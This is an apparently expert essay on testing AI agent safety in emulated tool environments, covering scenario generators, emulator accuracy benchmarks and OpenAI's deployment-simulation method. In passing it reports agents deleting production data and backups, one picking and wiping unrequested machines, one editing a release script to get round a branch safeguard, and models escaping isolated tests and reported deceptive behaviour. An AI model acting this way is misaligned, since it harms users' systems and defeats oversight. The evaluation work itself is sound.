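Writing a scenario for every hazard by hand is slow, so *ForesightSafety-SAGE* automates much of the work. It divides unsafe behaviour into 16 types and gives a specification for each, including the safe and risky courses of action, the pressure on the agent and the criteria for the judge. Experts wrote seven complete scenarios per type. A model expanded these into 100 candidates, and a filter kept 60 while limiting how many shared a theme or a tool behaviour. Including the expert-written scenarios, there were 67 per type and 1,072 in all. On average, the 12 agents tested behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs.

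Two human reviewers checked 160 of the generated scenarios for realism, suitable tools and the correct risk label, and 307 of their 320 judgments were passes. This is good evidence that the scenarios are sound, but the review cannot show whether any scenarios are missing. The generator works from 16 risk types chosen in advance, and each scenario's tools include actions already marked as unsafe. In one run, an agent closes a building permit while the fire inspection is still pending, and the program records a forbidden call. A deletion that does harm only because of an unlisted dependency would not be recorded this way.

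The length of the runs also matters. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* normally allows four turns. When the researchers repeated 180 scenarios with up to ten turns, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, and for instability over long tasks it rose from 62.9% to 80%. The researchers acknowledge that their environments do not fully reproduce ambiguity or unreliable tools.

Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, drew their scenarios from real crimes in US court records. They retrieved 5,770 opinions under the federal criminal code and had a model summarise what each defendant did. A computer could have helped in 2,296 of the cases. A model rewrote tasks from these in neutral language, and three judge models kept 836 of the 978 tasks. Song and Qi checked 30 of the tasks and found that 26 fully preserved the illegal intent. The other four described steps that would still help someone commit the crime.

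A generator that starts from court records doesn't have to invent the danger, but those records cover only some dangers. Criminal cases mostly concern people who meant to do wrong, so they will contribute little on the accidents that dominate the incident records. They also cover only crimes that came to light. In *ANCHOR*, the real record supplies only the task. An emulator in the style of ToolEmu writes the replies of the spreadsheets, mail and cloud services, and it can leave out a consequence even when the scenario comes from a real case.

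### A proposed test with planted incidents

Even with a complete set of scenarios, the evaluator does not know whether the emulator will simulate the resulting harm when the target takes a dangerous action. She could measure this with incidents whose outcomes she already knows. The test described next is a proposal, since no known published study has tested an emulator this way.

The tester collects documented incidents and removes the outcome from each. She gives the emulator the tool definitions and the situation just before the harmful action, in the same detail as in her ordinary scenarios, with no hint that something should go wrong. She then replays the action herself, without a target model, and counts how often the emulator produces the documented harm.

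Take the PocketOS deletion, which caused a 30-hour outage according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). To test whether an emulator reproduces the harm, the evaluator would describe the volume and the service that uses it, then send the deletion call. The emulator will probably reply "volume deleted", which is correct but doesn't mention the backups. The evaluator therefore follows every action with a fixed set of ordinary read-only calls, such as one that lists the backups, because asking whether the backups survived would give the answer away. If the emulator still shows them as available, it has missed the harm.

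The tester's description of the situation determines what the test measures. If it includes the fact that the backups are on the same volume, the emulator only has to work out the consequence. If it doesn't, the emulator has to come up with the dependency itself, which is much harder. Both results are useful, but the tester should count them separately.

Each incident also needs a harmless counterpart, for instance the same deletion with the backups in another account. Otherwise an emulator that turns every deletion into a disaster would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues built such controls for 106 of their 108 tests, and the five models they tested caused harm in at most 1% of the control sessions. The evaluator should also check press reports against a primary source, such as the company's own account. Of the 253 incident records Wang and colleagues collected, 76 needed a correction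 and two contradicted their sources.

Suppose that she replays 40 incidents once each and the emulator produces the harm in 26. That is 65%, but 40 incidents are a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of incidents and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

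*[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*.

If the emulator reproduces 65% of 40 incidents (*p* = 0.65, *n* = 40), the interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so the emulator might miss half of such harms or fewer than a quarter. With 160 incidents and the same share, the interval would still run from 57% to 72%. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the small number of incidents, and assumes that they are a fair sample of the dangers the tester cares about.

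She can replay each of the 14 misses 20 more times to see whether the emulator ever produces the harm, although even 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. She can also describe the action to the same model and ask what could go wrong. If the answer includes the harm, the model contains the relevant knowledge, and an instruction to consider side effects may be enough to make the emulator produce it. If not, she has to add the hazard to the sandbox, either in the emulator's instructions or as real code.

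### Why recent incidents make a better test

The 65% figure is probably too high if the emulator's model has read about the incidents. News stories and company reports enter training data, and a model that has read that a deletion at PocketOS also removed the backups can repeat that outcome without being able to predict a similar one on an unfamiliar system.

Wang and colleagues checked whether models recognise the incidents behind their tests. They showed three models the opening of each test, and the models named the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases. Models also repeated the harm in these 12 about as often as in the others. This is some reassurance about the agents under test, but an emulator can benefit from coverage of an incident without recognising it. For example, it may have learned from the coverage that some cloud providers keep backups on the same volume as the data.

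Incidents that became public after the model's training cut-off, the date when its training data end, avoid most of this problem. If an emulator's data end in May 2026, PocketOS counts as a known incident. In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an OpenAI agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac home directory during a cleanup. That case would fall after the emulator's cut-off. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* lists it.

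Splitting the 40 incidents by date could change the result considerably. Suppose that the emulator reproduced 20 of the 25 incidents from before the cut-off, or 80%, but only 6 of the 15 later ones, or 40%, with an interval of about 20% to 64%. For dangers nobody has written about yet, 40% is the better estimate. Its interval is wider, but there should be enough recent incidents to narrow it. Wang and colleagues counted 136 suitable incidents from the first ten months of 2026, about 14 a month, so an emulator whose data ended six months ago could be tested on roughly 80 later incidents.

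The evaluator should compare the date of an incident's first public report with the training cut-off of the exact model version, and turn off any web search. Even then, a later incident may repeat an old pattern, as PocketOS did nine months after Replit. Public incidents are also a selective sample. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts reflect who publishes, and harms that nobody noticed never reach a registry. A company's own reports of incidents and near misses can fill part of this gap. They concern the systems on which the target will work, and the emulator's model is unlikely to have seen them if they have stayed private.

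## Checking the emulator step by step against an executable system

Replaying known incidents tests an emulator only on the few actions that caused harm. A run consists mostly of ordinary calls, and the emulator's mistake on any of them can change what the target sees and does later. The evaluator can check ordinary calls by sending each one to both running code and the emulator and comparing the results. The emulator's *transition fidelity* is the share of calls for which its reply and change of state match what the real system would have produced.

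### Running the same call twice

Suppose the evaluator has an executable copy of the server in the disk-space test. She saves the state, sends the deletion call, stores the reply and the new state, and restores the original state before the next call. The difference between the two saved states shows what the call changed. She then gives the emulator the same call and the same starting state.

The comparison is valid only if the emulator and the executable system start from the same state. An emulator whose context doesn't mention volume 2 may reasonably answer "volume not found", which reveals nothing about how it handles deletions. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal applications, avoids this problem by inferring the prior state from each recorded call and loading it into the simulated tool. Its simulated tools are programs, not language models, but the same step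 works for an emulator.

The emulator's new state is harder to obtain, because most emulators write only a reply. The evaluator can ask the model to list the changes along with the reply, as Liu and colleagues do in EnvSimBench. She can also reuse the read-only calls from the test with planted incidents, send them to both systems and compare the answers. The second method tests the emulator as it will run, but covers only the parts of the state that those calls reveal.

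In EnvSimBench, a model receives the state *s*, the call *a* and the code of the tool. It returns a reply *ô* and a list *D* of changes, each of which adds, modifies or deletes a value at a named place in the state. A program applies *D* to *s*. The real code supplies the correct reply *o* and the correct new state *s′*, and each call gets two scores:

*Feedback Match = 1 if ô = o, otherwise 0*

*Config Match = 1 if Apply(s, D) = s′, otherwise 0*

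"Config" is short for configuration, which is what the researchers call the stored state. One wrong character in the reply gives a 0 for Feedback Match, and one wrong value in the state gives a 0 for Config Match. Suppose that deleting the archive volume makes four changes on the real server: the volume's record disappears, free space rises by 40 GB, an entry in the table of mounted volumes disappears, and the activity log gains a line. An emulator that gives the server's exact reply, "volume deleted, 40 GB freed", but lists only the first two changes gets 1 for Feedback Match and 0 for Config Match.

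### Results by number of changes

To collect test cases, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini work as an agent in 191 programmed environments, such as a fund management system and a login service with one-time codes. They recorded every call with its reply and the state before and after. From these records they chose 400 calls across 167 environments. Twenty fail with an error, 80 succeed without changing anything, and 300 change between one and 12 values. Each test case starts from the true state, so a mistake on one call cannot affect the next.

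| Model | Correct state, calls that change nothing | Correct state, calls that change something | Correct reply, calls that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% |

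Config Match ranges from 32.5% to 42.3% over all 400 calls, but this average is a poor guide because a quarter of the calls change nothing. An emulator that always reported no change would score 25%. A test in which the target mostly lists and reads would inflate the score further. An evaluator should therefore score the calls that change something separately, especially since the harm in a safety test usually comes from those calls.

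Accuracy also falls as a call changes more values. The original set has few calls for some numbers of changes, so Liu and colleagues built a second set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changes from zero to 12. The table gives the lowest and highest Config Match among the seven models.

| Values changed by the call | Original set (400 calls) | Larger set (1,300 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
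| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

When a call made five or more changes, many models returned an empty list, as if the call had done nothing. Difficulty also depends on how the changes are related. One call blocks a rental property's calendar for ten consecutive days, and most models got all ten entries right because the changes follow one pattern. Calls that change several unrelated things are much harder. In the login service, checking a one-time code changes five values in three records, and no model got all five.

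The models tended to miss side effects. Another call records the return of a piece of equipment, which updates four fields and creates a log record. Four models gave the equipment the same wrong status, a word that fits the business but doesn't appear in the code. GPT-5.4 got all four fields right but invented the log record's identifier. Among failures with three or more changes, models left out newly created items in 68% to 79% of the cases that required one. In a safety test, the missing item could be an alert, an audit entry or a customer message, any of which might be the first sign of harm.

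Models sometimes contradicted the state given in the prompt. In one example, the call marks a task as completed, and the state lists that task as in progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a message that the task was already completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned one citing a nonexistent unfinished task that had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7 returned one that the task could not be found.

### Correct replies that hide a wrong state

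An emulator's reply can match the real one word for word while the state behind it is wrong. The target and the judge cannot detect such a silent error from the reply. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Liu and colleagues report that 50% to 64% of the state failures in calls that change three or more values came with a correct reply.

Their tables imply a larger share. GLM-5 gave the correct reply to 198 of these 250 calls and the correct state for 42, so at least 156 of its 208 state failures, or 75%, were silent. The share is at least 61% for each of the other three models. The published range would fit if it were a share of all 250 calls instead of only the failures. Either way, a plausible transcript is weak evidence that the emulator has kept track of the state.

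Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 made fewer silent errors, but only because their replies rarely matched the real tool's. They tended to return only the message, such as "Security not found", without the structure that the real tool puts around it. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer simulators, since a mismatched reply can serve as a warning. This seems doubtful for a safety test. The format was often wrong when the state was right, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of an error in the state. An emulated test also has no real reply to compare with.

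A silent error can hide a hazard completely. Suppose again that the target refers to volumes by position and that the remaining volumes move up after each deletion. The target deletes volume 2, and the emulator confirms this correctly but keeps the old numbering. The target then deletes volume 3, which it believes holds old logs. In the emulated run it does, so the transcript shows two sensible deletions. On the real server, the customer database would have moved up to position 3, and the second command would have deleted it.

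### How strict the comparison should be

Exact matching penalises some differences that don't matter, most clearly in timestamps. No model can predict when the real code will run. In the one-time-code example, Qwen3.5 identified all five values that had to change, but it scored 0 because its verification time was 34 seconds off. Timestamps and similar values appear in 23% to 28% of the state failures with three or more changes.

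Clock values don't explain most of the failures. GPT-5.4 got the state right for 48 of the 250 calls with three or more changes, and about 57 of its failures involved a clock value. Even if those 57 calls had no other mistakes, correcting the clock values would raise its score only from 19% to 42%. An evaluator can remove the problem by stopping the clock in the executable copy and giving the emulator the same time.

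A more lenient comparison depends on how predictable each part of a reply is. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team on models trained to emulate environments, sorts the content into three classes. Results that follow from the agent's own actions, such as the contents of a file it has just written, must match exactly. Content that existed before the run, such as the installed version of a compiler, only has to be plausible and in the right format. Timestamps and process numbers only have to fall in a valid range.

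The Qwen team applied this rule to 2,170 recorded steps from terminals, software projects, web searches and other settings. A judge model compared each emulated reply with the real one and rated it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best emulator averaged 58.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five aspects. The scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct replies, and they cover only the reply, not the state.

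The middle class, "plausible", is risky in a safety test. The payroll job is on the server before the run begins, so a list of scheduled jobs that omits it would count as plausible. An evaluator who uses the three classes should require an exact match for anything that a hazard on her list depends on, and can be lenient about the rest.

Sample size also limits what a comparison can show. EnvSimBench's original set has only four to six calls for some numbers of changes, so one call moves the score for that group by 17 to 25 percentage points. With 100 calls per group, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% on calls that change one value (95% interval 72% to 88%) and 5% on calls that change five (95% interval 1.8% to 10.2%). The drop is real for this model, though the exact figures will differ for other tools and newer models.

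The main results also come from models run without their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. With reasoning on, Config Match for the calls that change something ranged from 19.0% to 24.7% across models. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10.0% to 19.0%, while no other model gained more than 2.4 points. On these calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of correct replies rose from 12% to 61%, but its share of correct states rose only from 17% to 20%. At least half of its state failures were therefore silent, meaning that the reply was correct but the state was wrong. Reasoning seems to have improved the format of its replies more than its tracking of the state.

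### When the emulator has only the conversation

EnvSimBench gives a model the complete current state and the tool's code, both of which most emulators lack. Liu and colleagues did this to separate errors in predicting a change from errors in remembering earlier changes. An emulator that has to infer the state from the conversation, as in the arrangement Hu and colleagues describe, may therefore make more errors than models do on EnvSimBench.

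*ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models under conditions closer to this, using them as honeypots, decoy computers that defenders set up to observe attackers. Each of its 1,032 sequences consists of three linked Linux commands, for instance three queries about one network interface. The model saw only the commands and its own earlier outputs. A judge model then compared each output with that of a real machine on meaning, type of information and general form.

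The best models produced a matching output for 30% of the commands on average, and most did worse in later rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 36% on the first command to 33% on the second and 19% on the third. Only 7% to 21% of the language models' sequences kept details such as addresses, ports and process numbers consistent throughout, compared with 45% for Cowrie, an older honeypot that answers from fixed scripts. Cowrie was perhaps more consistent because it supports so few commands.

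These results don't show the best the models could do, because every model used the same prompt and none had a stored state. The commands were also fixed in advance, so the third command could mention something that the emulated machine had never shown. The figures can't be compared directly with the EnvSimBench ones, because the tasks and the scoring differ. An evaluator can measure how much accuracy her own emulator loses without the current state by running the same set of calls twice, once with the state in the prompt and once with only the conversation. If the first score is much higher, the emulator's main weakness is memory, and storing the state outside the conversation should help. If both scores are low, the emulator gets the effects of the calls wrong even when it has the state.

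### A smaller model trained for the job

Liu and colleagues propose training a model specifically for emulation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with about four billion parameters, on 6,230 recorded calls from environments outside the benchmark. Of these calls, 1,000 fail, 1,000 change nothing, 2,000 make few changes and 2,230 make many.

The trained model reached a Config Match of 45.3% and a Feedback Match of 79.5%, compared with 42.3% and 80.5% for the best large model. Almost all of its advantage in Config Match came from calls that change one to four values. It got 2% of calls with five changes right and 12% of calls with seven to twelve changes, less than most of the large models. On all calls that change something, it scored 27%, compared with 23% for the best large model.

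The mix of training data strongly affected the results. A version trained only on calls that change the state had a higher overall Config Match, 47.5%, but replied incorrectly to every call that fails or changes nothing, because its training data contained no such calls. Such an emulator might send the target a success message for a deletion that the real server would have refused. Adding explanations that walk through the code step by step didn't consistently help. In a comparison with 5,000 training calls, they lowered overall Config Match from 35.0% to 30.3%.

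The researchers also replaced several large models with the small one in a system that generates practice environments for agents. With the small model, the system produced 204 environments that passed the quality check, up from 191, and costs fell by more than 90%. The researchers acknowledge that the check resembles the training data, so passing it is weak evidence of quality. For safety testing, cheaper emulation mainly allows more runs. These help only with dangers the model learned about in training, and a four-billion-parameter model has probably learned about fewer than a large one.

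Training helps much more when the environment is small and closed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained models of seven and eight billion parameters on 40,000 recorded runs of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The models predicted more than 99% of the game's next steps exactly, whereas the best model without this training reached 77% when shown three examples. On StableToolBench, a collection of calls to many different online services, the same kind of training reached only about 49%. A company's servers, with their many applications and undocumented connections, are probably more like StableToolBench.

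### From single steps to whole runs

An emulator that gets most single steps right can still make an error in most runs. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the probability that a run of *n* steps contains no error is *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, only about 36% of 20-step runs are free of error, and 21% of runs with 30 steps, Petri's default limit. For 90% of 20-step runs to be free of error, the emulator would have to get 99.5% of the steps right.

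At EnvSimBench's figure of 23% per call, the calculation puts the chance of getting five state-changing calls in a row exactly right at less than one in 1,000. This estimate is too low for the runs that matter, because exact matching counts harmless differences as errors.

Errors are also not independent. They cluster in difficult environments, so more runs are error-free than the formula suggests. If an emulator is perfect in half of the runs and 90% accurate per step in the other half, its average is still 95%, but 56% of 20-step runs contain no error. However, a single-step test always starts from the correct state, while in a live run the emulator continues from its own earlier mistakes, so the steps after the first error are likely to be less accurate than the single-step score suggests. For this reason, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators,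 warns that accuracy on single steps does not guarantee reliability over long runs.

Researchers can check an emulator directly by letting an agent complete a whole run in it, then repeating the same actions in the real environment. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, an agent completed 97% of ALFWorld tasks in an emulator that had only a plain prompt. When the researchers replayed those runs in the real game, 3% succeeded. The agent completed 93% of the tasks when it played the real game directly. In SciWorld, a similar game set in a science laboratory, success fell from 92.5% to 45% on replay.

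In one run, the agent tried to place a tissue box with a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The emulator accepted the command and treated the box as placed. After this one error, all its replies fitted the false state, so the agent appeared to finish a task that it had not done. An emulator with a stored state and a reference file built from recorded runs did much better on ALFWorld, where 88% of tasks succeeded in emulation and 85% on replay. In SciWorld the drop was still large, from 87.5% in emulation to 60% on replay.

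Other results show that many errors are harmless. In *From Word to World*, a trained model exactly predicted 79% of the steps in WebShop, a simulated online shop. At that rate, only 9% of ten-step runs would be error-free if errors were independent. Yet on replay, agents kept on average 67% of the success rate they had in WebShop itself. Drift was smaller when the run started from real search results, which is one reason to let real code handle some of the calls during a test.

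After the emulator's first wrong reply, the target acts on information that the real server would not have given it, so its later actions no longer show what it would have done on that server. The evaluator should record the step at which the first relevant difference appears in the replay. If this difference typically appears at step four of a 20-step run, the test supports conclusions about the first few steps and little beyond them.

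### Which state errors hide a hazard

Transition fidelity counts every difference from the real state, but only some differences affect the danger under test. In the disk-space example, the emulator may write the wrong time in the activity log or forget the entry in the table of mounted volumes. Either error gives a Config Match of 0. But if the payroll job is on the schedule and fails that night because its archive is missing, the emulator has still reproduced the hazard.

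An emulator can also list all four immediate changes correctly, score 1 on both measures, and still miss a later failure. Payroll fails only at its next nightly run, which the emulator may report as successful. To catch this, the evaluator has to compare the nightly run as a separate step in both systems. If the executable copy has no payroll job either, the two systems will agree, but both will be wrong about the company's real server.

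A more useful score for a safety test covers only the values that a hazard depends on. The tester's list of hazards already includes these values: the location of the backups, the order of the volumes, and the path that payroll reads. She can select the calls that trigger each hazard, run them through both systems, and count how often the emulator gets both the values and their consequences right. An emulator might match the full state after only 20 of 100 deletions, yet correctly report whether the backups survived after 85 of them.

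Suppose that in three of the remaining 15 errors the emulator loses backups that survive on the real server, and in the other 12 it keeps backups that the real deletion destroys. Those 12 errors would let a dangerous target pass, which is a reason to track the backups with a program instead of the emulator.

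## Giving the emulator real files, logs and connections

A program can track the backups because the evaluator knows in advance that they matter. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the evaluator can't write a program for every system it uses. If she has records of real work, she can let the emulator base its replies on them.

OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by rerunning past conversations, mostly from ChatGPT, with the new model. One part of the paper does the same with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers took about 120,000 runs in which GPT-5.4 had worked for OpenAI employees. They cut each one off after the last user message and had GPT-5.5 continue from there.

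GPT-5.5's continuation could include commands that edit files, change databases or send requests. Running these on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI has admitted that its models escaped isolated tests and broke into outside websites and services. Rebuilding every outside system as it stood during each conversation may also be infeasible. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.4 as the emulator, which they call a tool simulator, and gave it four aids.

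### What each aid can supply

The emulator can read the part of the original run that the researchers cut off. If GPT-5.5 makes a call that GPT-5.4 made in that run, the emulator can return the real reply, or adapt one if the call is only similar. The record also contains timeouts and lost connections, which an emulator rarely produces on its own. Williams and colleagues consider these important because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

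OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with that model, describes a case in which one failed lookup led to destructive actions. A user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find their names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later admitted that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. An emulator with no record of this session would quite likely have reported finding the machines the user had just named, and the run would have ended with three correct deletions.

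The record is less useful when the new model takes a different path, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose GPT-5.4 once did the disk-space task by listing the volumes and deleting some old logs. If the new model also lists the volumes, the emulator can return the true list. If it deletes the archive instead of the logs, the record contains neither the server's reply nor the payroll failure that would have followed. So the record doesn't help an evaluator when the new model does something dangerous that the old one didn't.

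The emulator has a container with the codebase at the commit (saved version) the employee was working on, including files not yet under version control. When a command needs no network or outside state, the emulator can run it there and return the real output. Edits persist, and a broken test fails for the real reason.

The container can also reveal dangers nobody has listed. If the payroll job's configuration is in the repository, a target that searches the code for the archive's path will find it, even if neither the evaluator nor the emulator's model knew that the job uses the archive. But the container holds only files. In the Replit incident, the test suite shared a database with the live site. A container would include the configuration file that names the database, so a careful target could notice the problem. If the target ran the tests anyway, the emulator would have to make up the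 result because the container would lack the customer records, and it could plausibly report that all tests passed.

The emulator can search a database of past calls and replies to see how a tool answered in other conversations. This should help most with format, which was a common weakness of some models in EnvSimBench. The database doesn't contain the state of the system in the current run, and the emulator might copy a file name or identifier from somebody else's session.

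Past replies are probably also biased towards the ordinary outcome. Most deletions succeed, so a search for earlier deletions will mostly return confirmations. An evaluator can counter this by having the search always include a few failed calls.

**Read-only connections.** The emulator can query real network services but cannot change anything in them. This offers the best chance of showing a dependency outside the repository that nobody has thought of. For example, if the target asks for the scheduled jobs and the emulator is connected to the company's real scheduler, the reply will include the payroll job and the path it reads.

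The connection cannot carry out the deletion, so the payroll job will not fail that night. The connection also creates a new source of contradictions, because the real service still lists the archive after the emulated deletion and the emulator has to omit it from every later reply. The dates may not match either, since the code comes from the day of the original conversation but a live service shows its current state, perhaps weeks later.

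Even a read-only request can do harm, because a web address or search query can carry a password to an outside server. The evaluator should therefore limit connections to services she has approved and check each request before it leaves the sandbox.

### From 11.6% to 49.5%

Williams and colleagues measured how realistic the replies were by having another model, a discriminator based on GPT-5.4, compare runs in pairs. The discriminator saw the shared beginning of a conversation followed by two endings in random order, one real and one emulated, and had to pick the real one. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it picked the emulated run by mistake, so 50% means that it did no better than chance. Anthropic has a similar measure for audits, called the realism win rate.

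Without the aids, the emulated run won 11.6% of the time, so the discriminator was right in nearly nine of ten pairs. With all four aids, the emulated run won 49.5% of the time. Each aid the researchers tested separately raised the win rate, and combining them raised it further.

OpenAI has reported similar comparisons in several system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes a version of the emulator with two aids, the original run and the code. The GPT-5.6 card lists all four aids. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mentions only that the emulator could run code in a reconstructed workspace.

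| Model under test | Aids described | Discriminator | Emulated run chosen as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Original run, code | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | None | Based on GPT-5.4 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | All four | Based on GPT-5.4 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Code in a rebuilt workspace | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% |

The April result suggests that the original run and the code provide most of the benefit, although the two GPT-5.5 tests may have differed in other ways. These are probably the aids to start with for an evaluator with a limited budget.

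With GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, the win rate fell to about 42%. The newer model may be better at spotting emulated replies, in which case the 50% result applies to only one discriminator and has to be measured again whenever a stronger one appears. But in the June test, GPT-5.4 produced the real ending and GPT-5.5 the emulated one, so a discriminator could also have told the endings apart by the agent's style, without using the tool replies. An evaluator can separate the two effects by rerunning the model that produced the record, since any remaining difference would then come mostly from the emulator.

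### What the discriminator cannot detect

Agents tuned both prompts over eight rounds, alternately improving the emulator's win rate and strengthening the discriminator. This is a tougher test than using a fixed discriminator, and the tuning probably removed many obvious giveaways. However, the emulator and the discriminator ran on the same model, so they may miss the same mistakes. A better check would use a discriminator from another developer and runs not used for tuning.

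A more basic problem is that the discriminator judges plausibility. In pairs where the target deletes the archive, the payroll job fails only after both transcripts have ended. The emulator could therefore win exactly half of those pairs without ever reproducing the harm.

Even when an omission is detectable, an average over many runs can hide it. Suppose an emulator is perfect in 99 runs out of 100 and detectably leaves out a hazard in the other. If the discriminator catches every omission and guesses on the rest, the win rate is 0.99 × 50% = 49.5%, the same as the figure in the June paper. The test therefore could not rule out that OpenAI's emulator left out hazards in 1% of runs, though it doesn't show that this happened.

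The actions that matter most are much rarer than one in 100. In the GPT-6 Astra test, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 emulated runs (0.063%) for actions at the second-highest severity level or above, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. If an emulator were recognisably fake in only that share of runs, its win rate would fall from 50% to 49.97%.

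Differences between groups of runs can also cancel out. If the emulated run wins 55% of pairs in the 80% of runs where most replies come from the container, and 30% in the 20% where the emulator invents the effects of outside calls, its overall win rate is exactly 50%. An evaluator should calculate the win rate separately for runs that contain an action from her hazard list.

The choice of runs also limits the result. Williams and colleagues sampled only traffic for which they had the full state of the code, and the GPT-6 Astra test used only tasks with a recoverable workspace. These samples may underrepresent work that depends mainly on databases, cloud machines or other people's systems, where a careless command can do the most damage. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated coding deployment that none of the models it tested could reliably tell from real data, but it still lists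 the coverage of its scenarios as a limitation.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives some stronger evidence than the win rate. When GPT-5.4 reran its own conversations in emulation, its rates of misaligned behaviour matched those in the real traffic "just about, within error bars". This compares behaviour directly, without relying on a discriminator. But a model that reruns its own conversations will tend to stay close to the original path, where the record helps most, so the agreement may be weaker for a new model.

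OpenAI's monitor also reads the target model's written reasoning, so it can flag a reckless action regardless of the outcome the emulator produces. In one of the GPT-6 Astra runs, the user had asked for an emergency release from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch, so the target edited the release script to make an exception and tried to use it. When the target doesn't foresee a harm, its reasoning won't show that it knew of the risk.

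### Rebuilding the environment from a record

Researchers can also build an executable sandbox from records of real use. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does this for coding agents, using anonymised records of users' sessions. For each session, it recovers the user's request and reconstructs the original workspace and execution environment. The model under test then works in this environment, and a judge model scores the result against criteria based on human judgement.

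Running the code avoids the invented outputs and lost changes that affect emulators. The selected sessions also cover a broader mix of work than SWE-bench, a coding benchmark of mostly programming and bug fixing. *Trace2Eval* can add new sessions periodically, so the tests reflect changes in how people use the agents.

It is meant to measure the quality of coding work, which an evaluator can largely judge from the files the agent leaves behind. A safety test also needs the systems around those files. An environment rebuilt from a session may have the right compiler and libraries, but the session alone is not enough to rebuild the company's payroll system. An evaluator who uses this method for the disk-space test still has to add the scheduler and the backups. She must also drop sessions whose environment she cannot rebuild, whereas OpenAI's emulator can improvise the missing parts.

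### Which calls to run and which to emulate

The evaluator can combine the two methods by choosing one for each call. She should run a call on a copy where possible and emulate it otherwise, but she should never rely on the emulator for the outcome of an action on her hazard list. In the disk-space test, the calls divide as follows.

| Call by the target | What should answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
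| Search the code for the archive's path | The container | The files are all there |
| List the volumes, before any change | The recorded reply | The original run made the same call in the same state |
| List the scheduled jobs | A snapshot of the real scheduler, or a read-only connection | The list may contain a job that nobody has mentioned |
| Delete a volume | A disposable copy of the server, or a program that stores the volumes, backups and jobs | The harm depends on what the deletion changes |
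| Ask a colleague whether finance needs the archive | The emulator | The reply is ordinary text |
| Open a ticket about the cleanup | The emulator, with the ticket saved | No hazard depends on it, but the target may look it up later |

A program should apply fixed rules to determine whether a command goes to the container or the emulator. In OpenAI's design, the emulator is a language model that can run commands in the container but still writes the reply itself, so it could shorten the real output or guess without running anything. Neither can happen when the program sends the command straight to the container and returns the exact output.

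Shell commands are hard to sort by their text, because a harmless-looking script may contact a database. The evaluator can run each command in a container with no network access. If the command tries to connect to something outside the container, the program stops it, restores the container to its state before the command and passes the call on according to the rules. Without the restoration, a half-finished script could leave behind files that the emulator has no record of.

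Similarly, recorded replies are safe to reuse only while the relevant state is unchanged. Once the target has deleted a volume, a recorded list of volumes is wrong, and the program that stores the state should answer instead. The same program can correct replies from read-only connections. For example, if the target has deleted an archive in the sandbox, the live service still lists it, and the program can remove it from the reply.

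Sometimes the evaluator cannot copy a system that a hazard depends on. She can still let the target try the action, but she should then end the run, judge the action by what the target knew, and record the outcome as unknown. The emulator could continue the run, but everything after that point would depend on a result it had invented.

She should also log whether real code or the emulator produced each reply. Suppose real code produced 180 of the 200 replies in a batch of runs, but the emulator wrote all 12 replies to deletions. Then 90% of the replies are real, but the test offers no evidence from real code of what the deletions would have done.

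## Checking whether the tested model notices the emulation

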